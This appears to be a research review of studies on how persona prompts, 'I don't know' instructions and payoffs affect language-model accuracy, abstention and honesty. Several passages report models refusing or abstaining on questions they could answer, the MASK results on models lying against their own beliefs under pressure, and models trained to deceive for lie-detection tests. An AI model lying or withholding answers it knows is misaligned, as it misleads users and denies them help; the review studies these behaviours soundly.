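Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly whatever its role. On the other 20, trivial details of the wording determine whether it answers correctly, so each role has an independent 50% chance on each question. Every role then has a true accuracy of 60%. If ten roles are tested and a question counts as correct when any of them gets it right, the chance that all ten fail on a given unstable question is 1 in 1,024, so the "best role per question" scores about 70%. That looks like a 10-point gain, although no role is better than any other.

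Picking one role for the whole test inflates the result less than picking the best role for each question. The same applies to the best of 11 emotional appeals in the EmotionPrompt study. In this example, the top-scoring of 162 roles would reach about 66% by luck and fall back to 60% on new questions. Picking the best answer to each question inflates multiple-choice scores especially, because ten random guesses among four options include the right answer 94% of the time.

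If some roles really suit some questions, it should be possible to learn the pattern on one set of questions and use it on another. Zheng and colleagues tried several ways. One picked the role most similar in wording to the question. Another predicted the question's subject, with 78% accuracy, and used the role that had worked best in that subject. A third directly predicted which roles would succeed. Most of these methods did only slightly better than picking a role at random, and for the Qwen model they did worse. A better method might find a pattern, but so far the results look much like the invented example.

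### Experts, laypeople and toddlers on harder tests

In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested six commercial models on harder questions. They used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a science test on which people with PhDs in the relevant field score 65%, and 300 MMLU-Pro questions in engineering, law and chemistry. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each answered every question 25 times under each prompt. The roles included world-class experts in the question's field and in other fields, a layperson, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

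On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona significantly improved any model's accuracy, even when the persona's field matched the question. The only significant gain came from the young child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 16.4). Basil and colleagues regard this as a quirk of that model, and one odd result among dozens of comparisons is not very surprising. The layperson, young child and toddler personas all lowered o4-mini's accuracy, and the toddler persona also lowered GPT-4o's.

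On MMLU-Pro, expert roles brought no significant gain for five of the six models, and the comparisons included nine significant losses. For the sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, all five expert roles improved accuracy modestly, with the engineering expert adding 8.9 points (3.3 to 14.8). Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such benefit.

These intervals extend about six points in each direction despite the 25 repetitions, because repeating a question reduces the randomness in the model's answers to it but doesn't add new questions. The study could therefore easily have missed a gain of two or three points. All prompts, including the baseline, also came with a system prompt calling the model "a very intelligent assistant", which may have reduced the effect of adding an expert role.

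Giving a model an expert role outside the question's field could also stop it from answering. In such roles, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined an average of 10.56 of 25 attempts per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. These refusals would limit accuracy to about 58% even if every remaining answer were right, so a drop in accuracy under such a role doesn't show that the model's answers got worse. The refusals also weren't honest in the sense used here, since the model still had the same stored knowledge and declined because of its assigned role.

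In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, co-author Lennart Meincke says that people expected a lot from personas when language models first came out, "but it matters less today". This may be because developers now train chatbots to answer as competently as they can by default.

### Lower knowledge scores, mixed writing scores

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) report that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU. Accuracy was 71.6% without an expert persona, 68.0% with a very short one, such as "You are a mathematician," and 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens. The full test has 14,042 questions, so chance can't explain these differences. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts, and that longer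 personas interfere more, but they didn't test this mechanism directly.

They also tested writing and other open-ended tasks with MT-Bench, where another language model rates answers from 1 to 10. In their first analysis, long expert personas raised scores in five of eight categories, including writing, extracting information from a text (+0.65) and science (+0.60), but lowered the coding score by 0.65. They later compared five models' scores with each model's default prompt and with an expert persona matched to the category, and the results were less consistent.

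| Model | MMLU accuracy | Writing | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% → 69.0% | 7.20 → 7.30 | 6.15 → 6.35 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% → 58.4% | 8.05 → 7.45 | 8.98 → 6.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% → 46.3% | 7.35 → 7.20 | 5.55 → 7.20 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% → 50.5% | 7.95 → 7.70 | 7.61 → 6.80 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% → 34.4% | 7.60 → 6.25 | 7.00 → 6.90 |

Each category has only ten questions, and most of these scores have standard errors of 0.3 to 0.6. Llama's gain in extraction is probably real, but Qwen's small gains could easily be noise, and Mistral got worse at both tasks. MMLU accuracy, by contrast, fell in all five models.

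Llama's accuracy on MMLU's social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so forgotten facts can't explain the size of the loss. With the same "helpful assistant" persona, its accuracy on a mixed group of other subjects fell only from 74.2% to 68.0%. Hu and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D, so the added text may have biased it toward certain letters. Removing Llama's default system prompt without adding a persona also lowered its accuracy, to 64.0%. The smaller losses in Qwen and Mistral are therefore a better guide to how much a persona lowers accuracy.

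One of their examples shows an error that letter preferences can't explain. Asked for the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice, Mistral without a persona correctly gave 35/36. With a mathematician persona, it counted nine outcomes with a total below 3, when there is only one.

### Answers that sound more expert

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how a role changes full answers, which multiple-choice tests can't show. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5. The accuracy rating was 4.054 without a role and 4.052 with a general expert role. With the expert role, the rating for expert depth rose from 3.638 to 3.823, while clarity fell from 4.896 to 4.716. Readers could easily mistake the added depth for greater accuracy.

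Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, found a similar pattern with newer models. They took real user requests that assigned a role and compared eight models' responses with and without it. With the role, expert depth improved in most models, by almost 8 percentage points of the scale for GPT-5.4 and nearly 20 for some Qwen models, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one case, the words "as a data scientist" led a model to include a warning that the standard fluid treatment for sepsis can be dangerous for patients with brain injuries, which was missing from its answer without the role. The model evidently had this knowledge already, so a role can sometimes bring out relevant facts when the question leaves open what the answer should include.

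The roles raised scores for domain correctness when the main language model judged the answers, but the effect changed direction with judges from other model families. With the roles, most models also gave slightly more unsupported details, such as statistics and names of institutions. This increase disappeared after an adjustment for length, so the roles seem to have added them mainly by making answers longer. Ji and colleagues didn't check whether these details were false.

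### Why roles can lower accuracy more easily than they raise it

In these experiments, roles that imply ignorance lowered accuracy more often than expert roles raised it. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the toddler role lowered accuracy in four of the six models in the study by Basil and colleagues. The conspiracy-theorist prompt given to GPT-3 also reduced true and informative answers on TruthfulQA. A model can always withhold or distort a fact it has stored, but an expert role, like an honesty instruction, can't supply a fact the model lacks. A model that already answers as well as it can also has little room to improve.

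The strongest evidence that expert roles help comes from Luz de Araujo and colleagues, who tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert roles improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78–100% of tasks, depending on the model and type of expert. The significant average gains came from roles that another language model tailored to each question, such as "expert in Minoan civilization". Because that model had seen the question, the roles may have worked partly as hints about what to recall. Fixed expert roles, including an expert in fact-checking for TruthfulQA, had no significant effect on average.

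Irrelevant persona details often lowered accuracy. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour lowered it by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. That figure exaggerates the typical effect, because the test compares the baseline with the worst of 12 names or six colours. However, names and colours also lowered accuracy on average.

Strong models don't always become less accurate when told to. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), models played Norwegian fifth-graders taking a reading test. Real students averaged 68.7%, while the most capable models, including GPT-5.4, scored close to 98%. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites similar results from more than 20 models, where the more capable ones had particular trouble suppressing their knowledge. The reading test may have been too easy for a role to matter. The toddler prompt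 also gave the model an absurd belief to act on, while "fifth-grade student" doesn't specify which mistakes to make.

### From expertise to honesty

An expert persona specifies how much the speaker knows, while an honesty instruction specifies how the model should behave. Because a speaker can have expertise without honesty, or the reverse, the persona experiments are mainly relevant to the idea that an honesty instruction improves accuracy by making the model imitate better authors. If that worked well, naming the right expert should have raised scores on knowledge tests, but it mostly didn't.

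MMLU and GPQA mostly test specialist knowledge, so this conclusion may not extend to popular falsehoods, which are the focus of the persona hypothesis. Truthful and untruthful authors disagree about those, so an honest or careful persona might help more with them. The fact-checker prompt that raised TruthfulQA scores fits this idea, although most of its gain probably came from reasoning.

Some of the personas used by Hu and colleagues also contained explicit requests for accuracy. The long version of their mathematician persona included an instruction to double-check every calculation and ended with "Accuracy is your highest value." With matched expert prompts, mathematics scores fell in four of the five models, most of all in Mistral, from 9.05 to 6.10. Several of these drops are within the margin of error, but the request for accuracy clearly didn't produce a general improvement. The persona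 for extracting information included an instruction not to fabricate anything missing from the text, and Llama improved most on this task. Because each persona combined expertise with instructions about conduct, the comparison doesn't show which part caused the changes in scores.

Multiple-choice tests also provide little evidence about whether an honesty instruction makes a model admit ignorance. Hu and colleagues' letter scoring always selects one of the four options, so the model can't abstain. The refusals by Gemini 2.5 Flash show that a role can greatly affect how often a model abstains when it is free to decline.

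A role might even weaken an honesty instruction in the same prompt. Ji and colleagues gave the models simple rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly eight sentences or avoiding commas. Adding a role reduced the share of responses that followed all the rules by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model, and longer answers didn't explain the drop. The researchers didn't test a rule such as "say so if you don't know", so it's worth checking that a model still follows it when the prompt first says "you are a leading cardiologist".

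## Experiments that invite the model to say "I don't know"

A line such as "say so if you don't know" gives the model the option not to answer, unlike a request to tell the truth or act as an expert. Whether the model should decline to answer depends on how likely its answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### When answering pays

In the 100-question example, a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *L* points. An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points on average, which is more than zero only if *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *L*. If the tester sets *L* to *t*/(1 − *t*), answering scores better on average than abstaining exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

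For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same average score. The penalty is 1 point for *t* = 0.5 and 9 points for *t* = 0.9. At *t* = 0 there is no penalty, and any answer with some chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining.

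The rule applies to each answer separately. A model that follows it correctly answers only when its chance of being right is above *t*, so its accuracy on the questions it answers should also be above *t*. To follow the rule correctly, the model needs realistic confidence. If it is 90% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time, it will give them all at *t* = 0.75 and lose an average of 0.2 points per answer.

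### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests score models as if *t* were zero. OpenAI argues in its 2025 paper on hallucination that this is a main reason models still guess after training. If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits uncertainty while the other always guesses, the one that guesses scores higher, so developers who tune their models for such tests will end up favouring guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks listed in the paper give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may give some. Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that even a random guess on a four-option multiple-choice question earns a quarter of a point on average.

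OpenAI proposes that each test question state a confidence threshold in a line such as "Answer only if you are > *t* confident", followed by the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. (The paper gives the penalty for a wrong answer at *t* = 0.75 as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3.) Some human exams, including earlier versions of the SAT, have also taken off marks for wrong answers and told students so in advance.

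The argument for an explicit threshold is that the right level of caution depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Heavier penalties favor more cautious models, so a test that doesn't state its penalty rewards whichever model happens to suit it. With a stated threshold, one model could be best at every level by adjusting how often it answers. The paper recommends adding thresholds to the tests that developers already compete on, such as the programming test SWE-bench, because a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh all the others.

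All this concerns what developers should measure and train for. The paper doesn't test whether existing models would follow such a line if a user added it to a prompt.

### Questions nobody could answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some of the unanswerable questions lacked necessary details, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. Others contained false premises or were about the future. Abstention included asking for the missing detail, correcting the premise or adding clear caveats. A small language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels in 88% of a checked sample.

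The main score was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Qwen 2.5 32B had the best average, 71%. Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion, so size hardly mattered.

Kirichenko and colleagues then added a long system prompt with instructions to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing when the evidence was insufficient, question false assumptions, and ask for clarification when a request was unclear. This raised recall for both standard and reasoning models without significantly lowering precision (the share of abstentions that were correct). The prompt described the types of question in the benchmark, so a vaguer line such as "be honest about what you don't know" might achieve less.

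Precision can also stay fairly stable while a model abstains on many more answerable questions. If a model abstains on 65 of 100 unanswerable questions and 3 of 100 answerable ones, its precision is 96%. If a new prompt raises those numbers to 90 and 8, its precision is still 92%, although it now abstains on more than twice as many answerable questions.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. They compared two reasoning models with the models those were built from.

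| Change | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B → s1.1 | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |

Recall fell by an average of 24 percentage points. One question was how fast the top of a sliding ladder was moving, with the ladder's length and every other speed left out. In its reasoning, the s1.1 model identified the missing length and tried several values, then picked one of the four listed answers anyway. This kind of doubt often appeared in reasoning traces but was often missing from the final answers.

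The test procedure may explain part of the fall. The researchers cut off reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and inserted words such as "Final Answer:", which encourage a definite answer. They also tested only two pairs of models. For OpenAI's o1, more reasoning effort had no consistent effect. On science questions with missing context, its recall was 63% at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

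*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, a much smaller study, used 50 questions that models were supposed to answer from a supplied text, but only ten had an answer there. The abstention instruction sharply reduced hallucinations overall and eliminated them in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It worked even when two sources contradicted each other, although without it GPT-4o-mini always picked a side. A separate software check blocked answers that changed between attempts or had little support in the text. It missed 70% of those contradictions because the model picked the same side every time.

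Each of these two models needlessly abstained on 10% of the answerable questions, but that is only one question out of ten, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The perfect result is also uncertain, because zero errors on 40 questions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%.

The same study gave the models 100 TruthfulQA questions with an empty text. When instructed to abstain without evidence, both GPT-4o models abstained on every question, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62. GPT-4o surely knew some of the answers, so the instruction can suppress correct answers from memory. This is useful for a tool that should only summarize documents, but not for a general assistant.

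### Obscure facts and stated payoffs

Unanswerable questions don't show whether a model can tell which ordinary facts it has learned. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested this with PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about little-known people and things. Each question has an answer, but the models often get it wrong.

The researchers compared three prompts. The first contained only the question, and the second added a request to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The third, I-CALM, combined a request for a confidence score, stated payoffs of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, and five principles, including "Always tell the truth" and "Treat all topics with respect and humility". When a model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess to see which correct answers it had withheld. The last two columns of the table are calculated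 from their published rates.

| Model | Prompt | Questions answered | Accuracy when answering | Accuracy | Accuracy including forced guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 97% | 46.7% | 45% | 46% |
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" | 29% | 78.0% | 23% | 48% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 64.5% | 36% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 100% | 55.6% | 56% | 56% |
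| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" | 70% | 67.5% | 48% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 71% | 67.8% | 48% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 96% | 31.7% | 31% | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" | 0.2% | 87.9% | 0.2% | – |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 48.5% | 22% | 27% |

In every case, accuracy rose on the questions the models chose to answer and fell across all questions. In the last column, where the models had to answer everything, they got roughly the same share right whatever the prompt, though Llama did slightly worse with I-CALM. The instructions therefore changed which answers the models gave to the user, with little effect on what they could answer.

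The effect of the plain "I don't know" line varied widely between models. Llama almost stopped answering, which makes the prompt useless for that model. GPT-5 mini withheld 53% of the answers it would have got right, compared with 19% under I-CALM, and Zong and colleagues call its abstention excessive.

That judgement depends on how heavily errors are penalised. If a wrong answer loses one point and an abstention scores zero, both prompts give GPT-5 mini about 16 points per 100 questions. If a wrong answer loses three points, the plain line scores about 3 points per 100 questions, I-CALM scores −24, and the question alone scores −110. With that larger penalty, answering gains points on average only when the chance of being right is above 75%, so someone who wants answers only at that confidence is better served by the plain line, even though it looks too cautious.

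The models also didn't follow I-CALM's payoffs very well, though the payoffs did make them more cautious. With 0.4 points for abstaining, answering has a higher expected score only if the probability of being correct, *p*, satisfies *p* − (1 − *p*) > 0.4, which means *p* has to exceed 70%. Accuracy on answered questions should therefore be above 70%, but none of the three models reached 70%. Each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

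To see what each part of the prompt contributed, Zong and colleagues removed the parts one at a time for GPT-5 mini. The five principles are the part closest to an ordinary honesty instruction. Adding them to the rest of the prompt lowered the share of questions answered from 68% to 56% and raised accuracy on the questions answered from 58% to 64%. Per 100 questions, the model gave about 8 fewer wrong answers and 3 or 4 fewer right ones. Wrong answers made up most of that drop but only 42% of the answers given without the principles, so the model didn't withhold answers at random.

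Without the request for a confidence score, GPT-5 mini answered only 25% of the questions, so having to state a number seems to have kept it from abstaining too often. The score is useful even without the rest of the prompt. When the researchers discarded GPT-5 mini's least confident answers until the same share remained as under I-CALM, 67.7% of those left were right, slightly more than with I-CALM. For Llama this method did worse than I-CALM (42.9% against 48.5%), and for Gemini it made little difference.

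### Severe penalties that changed little

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports very different results. It tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, on school mathematics (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA) and graduate-level science (GPQA). Every prompt allowed the model to reply "I don't know". Some also specified a score of one point for a correct answer, none for abstaining, and a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer.

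With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% confident. A model that answered 100 questions and got 96 right would score −304. Yet on GSM8K the models almost never abstained, and their error rates stayed about the same as the penalty rose. On MedQA they got 6–36% of the questions wrong and didn't abstain once in about 70,000 responses. This is odd, because "I don't know" was option E on both MedQA and GPQA, and several of the same models chose it on GPQA. Medical exam questions may strongly suggest that one of the usual options is right, but the zero could also come from an error in how the researchers read the answers.

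On GPQA, the hardest test, GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of questions when wrong answers carried no penalty and on 20.8% when the penalty was 100 times the reward for a right answer. DeepSeek-Chat's abstention rate rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. The paper's summary that frontier models "almost never abstain" is therefore too strong for this test, although GPT-4o still answered about four in five questions with the penalty in place.

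Two of the school problems show how close the decision between answering and abstaining can be. With a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 identified a question about salaries as ambiguous, wrote in its reasoning that "I don't know" was the safest reply, and then gave a wrong number. With a penalty of 25, R1 abstained on an easy question about kittens. A family had adopted 7, one of its cats had three times as many, and another had 12, so the answer is 40. R1 lost the point because it did not resolve whether "now" meant during or after a phone call.

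### What may explain the difference

Payoffs are one likely reason. Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty and always gave zero points for abstaining. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty from 1 to 100, GPT-5 mini's error rate among the answers it gave stayed at 42–43%. When they instead raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40, the error rate fell to 29%. A fully rational model would have abstained on nearly everything in both cases, so the difference doesn't come from sound reasoning about payoffs. Rewarding models for saying "I don't know" seems to work better than penalizing them for errors. The wording may matter too, since the prompts with penalties told the model to "provide an answer that maximizes the expected reward", which sounds like a request for an answer.

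The two studies also made different comparisons. Zong and colleagues' basic prompt didn't mention abstaining, so the change they measured includes the effect of offering that option. Mohamadi and colleagues offered it even in the condition without penalties. Their flat results show that threatening penalties adds little when the model has already been told it can abstain, but they don't show that offering the option has no effect.

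The tasks also differ. On GSM8K most models got 85–96% of the questions right, so under a mild penalty they had few answers worth withholding. On PopQA all three models got 44–69% of their answers wrong when given only the question. Doubt may also be easier to detect when a model barely remembers a name than when it has made an unnoticed mistake in a calculation. Even closely related models behave differently across tests. GPT-5 mini answered 97% of PopQA when the prompt didn't mention abstaining, while in Kalai and colleagues' test with SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini left 63% of the questions unanswered before they added a scoring rule.

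Results also differ between models. The same short line made Llama 3 8B stop answering, while Gemini still answered 70% of the questions. No study has varied the payoffs, the task and the model together, so it isn't known how much each contributes. Most of the models that didn't respond to the penalties date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Penalties during training

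Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that developers have to build penalties into training. In their method, called Reinforced Hesitation, a model earns one point for a correct answer, gets nothing for abstaining, and loses a set number of points for a wrong answer. Unlike the announced payoffs, these points change the model's weights. The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with different penalties and tested them on 2,538 difficult mathematics problems.

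| Penalty in training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 worked well. Wrong answers fell by about five points and correct ones by less than one, so most of the questions the model stopped answering were ones it would have got wrong. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 reduced correct answers by 19 points and errors by 2.5, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than seven times as much harm as a right one does good. In an earlier experiment with logic puzzles, with a penalty of 20, the model abstained on every puzzle.

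These results come from small models on mathematics and puzzles, and the researchers didn't test the same models with prompts alone, so the contrast with the 11 frontier models isn't a clean comparison of training and prompting. In an experiment more directly relevant to instructions, they trained a single model on varying penalties and stated the current penalty in each prompt, so that a user could later set the level of caution. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the range of stated penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained copies.

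### Right answers lost to caution

Abstaining discards the most correct answers when a model is usually right. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tested a procedure in which the model lists the information it needs, rates its confidence in each item, and answers only if its average confidence is high enough. Eleven models, including GPT-5.5, took a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

With a cut-off of 0.9, accuracy on answered questions rose from 86.9% to 89.7%, and the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 13.1% to 8.9%. Both measures improved in all eleven models. But the models answered only 87.6% of the questions, and the share of all questions answered correctly fell from about 87% to 79%. Şenol counts 69% of the abstentions as "lost value" and 31% as correct abstentions. The models gave up about two right answers for each error they avoided, so abstaining improves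 the total score only if a wrong answer loses more than about two points for every point a right answer earns. That penalty corresponds to a cut-off of about two thirds.

The same method could look far better on a harder test. If a model is right 87% of the time, even its less certain answers will often be correct, so abstaining helps only if the model can predict its own errors very well. On PopQA, where GPT-5 mini was wrong more often than right, I-CALM removed more than three wrong answers for each right one it withheld. The value of inviting a model to abstain therefore depends on how hard users' questions are, and the person writing the system prompt may not know that in advance.

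### The same instruction, very different models

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test, run by the company Artificial Analysis, of 6,000 factual questions from fields such as law, health and software. The models have no search tools, and they always receive the same instruction to answer only if confident, since abstaining is better than a wrong answer. The hallucination rate is close to the one defined earlier, except that the denominator also includes partly correct answers.

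In the November 2025 results, the hallucination rate was 81% for GPT-5 at high effort, 64% for Grok 4 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, so for every 100 questions GPT-5 failed to get right, it gave a wrong answer to 81. All the models received the same instruction, so its wording can't explain the differences.

More accurate models don't always guess less. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, while Haiku, which guessed far less often, answered only 16% of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis also publishes an index that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. Haiku scored higher than GPT-5 on this index, at about −6 against −10. A model that declined every question would score zero and rank fourth, because only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

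A model can also lower its hallucination rate by withholding right answers. Suppose it answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 20. Its hallucination rate is 50%. If it then withholds 20 of its right answers, the rate falls to 33%, though it makes the same number of errors. Forced guesses like those in the PopQA experiment would reveal this, but Jackson and colleagues describe no such step. They also have no condition without the instruction, so the test can't show whether Claude 4.5 Haiku abstains because of the instruction or would do so anyway.

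## Experiments on models that state what they do not believe

An honesty instruction can correct the most answers when a model answers a plain question correctly but is led to say the opposite in another context. For instance, a model playing a company's press officer might deny a product fault that it would confirm if asked plainly. How much an instruction can improve accuracy in such cases depends on how often models contradict their beliefs and how often those beliefs are true.

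### How MASK compares statements with beliefs

Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark, published in March 2025, to measure directly whether models contradict their own beliefs. They released 1,000 of its 1,500 examples and withheld the other 500 to detect overfitting to the public ones. Each example concerns a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

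The researchers establish the model's belief by asking about the claim three times, with a system prompt saying only that the model is a helpful assistant. For yes-or-no claims, they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If not, the researchers treat the model as having no belief about that claim. In a separate conversation, the model receives a pressure prompt, written by a person, that gives it a reason to state a falsehood without telling it to lie. Another language model identifies which version of the claim each answer supports, and a program compares the results. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, but an evasive answer or a refusal does not.

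A separate accuracy score compares the model's belief with the truth. It covers only what the model says under neutral questioning, so a model can score well and still give mostly false answers under pressure.

The pressure takes six forms. Some prompts ask for invented statistics or disinformation, and some ask the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. Others give the model facts in private and encourage it to tell the user something else, so no belief question is needed. Ren and colleagues left out obvious fiction. They also left out prompts that claim new evidence, because these might change the model's belief rather than lead the model to contradict it.

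Hand labels for 150 examples agreed with the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases. GPT-4o was also asked, after each answer, to step out of its role and report whether it had told the truth. Its reports matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or clearly dishonest.

### Low lying rates without many honest answers

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Lying rates ranged from 13.1% for Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, to 63.0% for Grok 2. The table's fourth column is 100% minus the first two percentages, and covers evasion, refusals and missing beliefs.

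| Model | Stated its belief | Lied | Neither | Accuracy of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8% | 53.5% | 25.7% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.5% | 21.5% | 51.0% | 33.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

The benchmark's honesty score is one minus the lying rate. Llama-3.2-1B has the best score in the table, 86.9%, although it stated its belief less often than any other model listed. Its lying rate was low partly because it had few beliefs to contradict.

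The benchmark's best-known result is that models trained with more compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) tended to have more accurate beliefs but lie more often under pressure. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score. The negative correlation weakened when Ren and colleagues excluded claims on which a model had no belief. It disappeared when they also used a stricter score that counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts. The results clearly show that more training compute didn't prevent lying, but they are weaker evidence that it causes lying.

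The rates don't predict how often models lie in ordinary use. The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke falsehoods and kept only those that had drawn a deceptive answer from an AI.

Under such pressure, though, an honesty instruction could make answers much more accurate. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of the examples and had accurate beliefs in 78.6%. If the beliefs it contradicted were about as accurate as the others, an instruction that always made it state its belief instead of lying would correct roughly 35 of every 100 answers.

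### A request for honesty against a request to mislead

Ren and colleagues tested an honesty instruction on only two models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. They put a "developer" prompt asking the model to respond "in a way that is honest and truthful" before the original pressure prompt. The honesty score rose by 12.2 percentage points for the 7B model and 8.8 for the 13B model. Based on the lying rates in the main results, lies fell from 21.5% to about 9% of examples for the 7B model and from 24.7% to about 16% for the 13B model.

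The instruction clearly reduced lying, but it may not have produced more correct answers. The score rises equally whether a model replaces a lie with an evasion or with the truth, and Ren and colleagues report only this score for the experiment. Llama-2-7B also had accurate beliefs about only a third of the claims, so even a perfectly honest version would often have been wrong.

The comparison has no control prompt. The developer text also told the model to be a helpful assistant, and that alone might have weakened the role in the pressure prompt. Meta released both models in July 2023, and they were well behind the best models by the time MASK appeared.

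A second method trains a small set of extra weights to push the model's activations towards an "honest" pattern. It raised the score by 6.6 points for the smaller model and 13.1 for the larger. Neither method was better for both models.

The "Accuracy First" prompt described earlier raised the same score by much more, perhaps partly because the model it was tested on started at 12%, while Llama-2-7B started at about 79%. But an empathetic prompt that didn't put accuracy first produced most of the same gain, so the lack of a control prompt in the Llama experiment is a serious weakness.

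### Newer models on the same test

An honesty instruction has little to correct in some newer models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results published by Anthropic, gives MASK honesty scores of 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score would be 73.4%, based on the lying rate that Ren and colleagues measured. If a model lies in fewer than 5% of these examples, even an instruction that stopped all lying would raise its score by less than five points. Part of the improvement since Claude 3.7 Sonnet could come from more evasion, which the score doesn't penalize.

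Other developers' models haven't all improved in this way. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews an independent test of seven newer models. Accuracy still rose with training compute, but most of the seven were about as honest as the original trend predicted, or less honest. Two were much more honest than predicted, and both were at or near the top for accuracy. Highly capable models therefore don't necessarily lie under pressure, and how much an honesty instruction can improve a model's honesty probably depends on how the developer trained it.

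### Models trained to deceive

In MASK, the prompt gives the model a reason to lie. Researchers can also train a model to deceive and then test methods for making it tell the truth. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared such methods in five settings where models make statements they appear to believe are false. Three settings used models that researchers had explicitly trained to lie, and the other two relied on pressure in the prompt.

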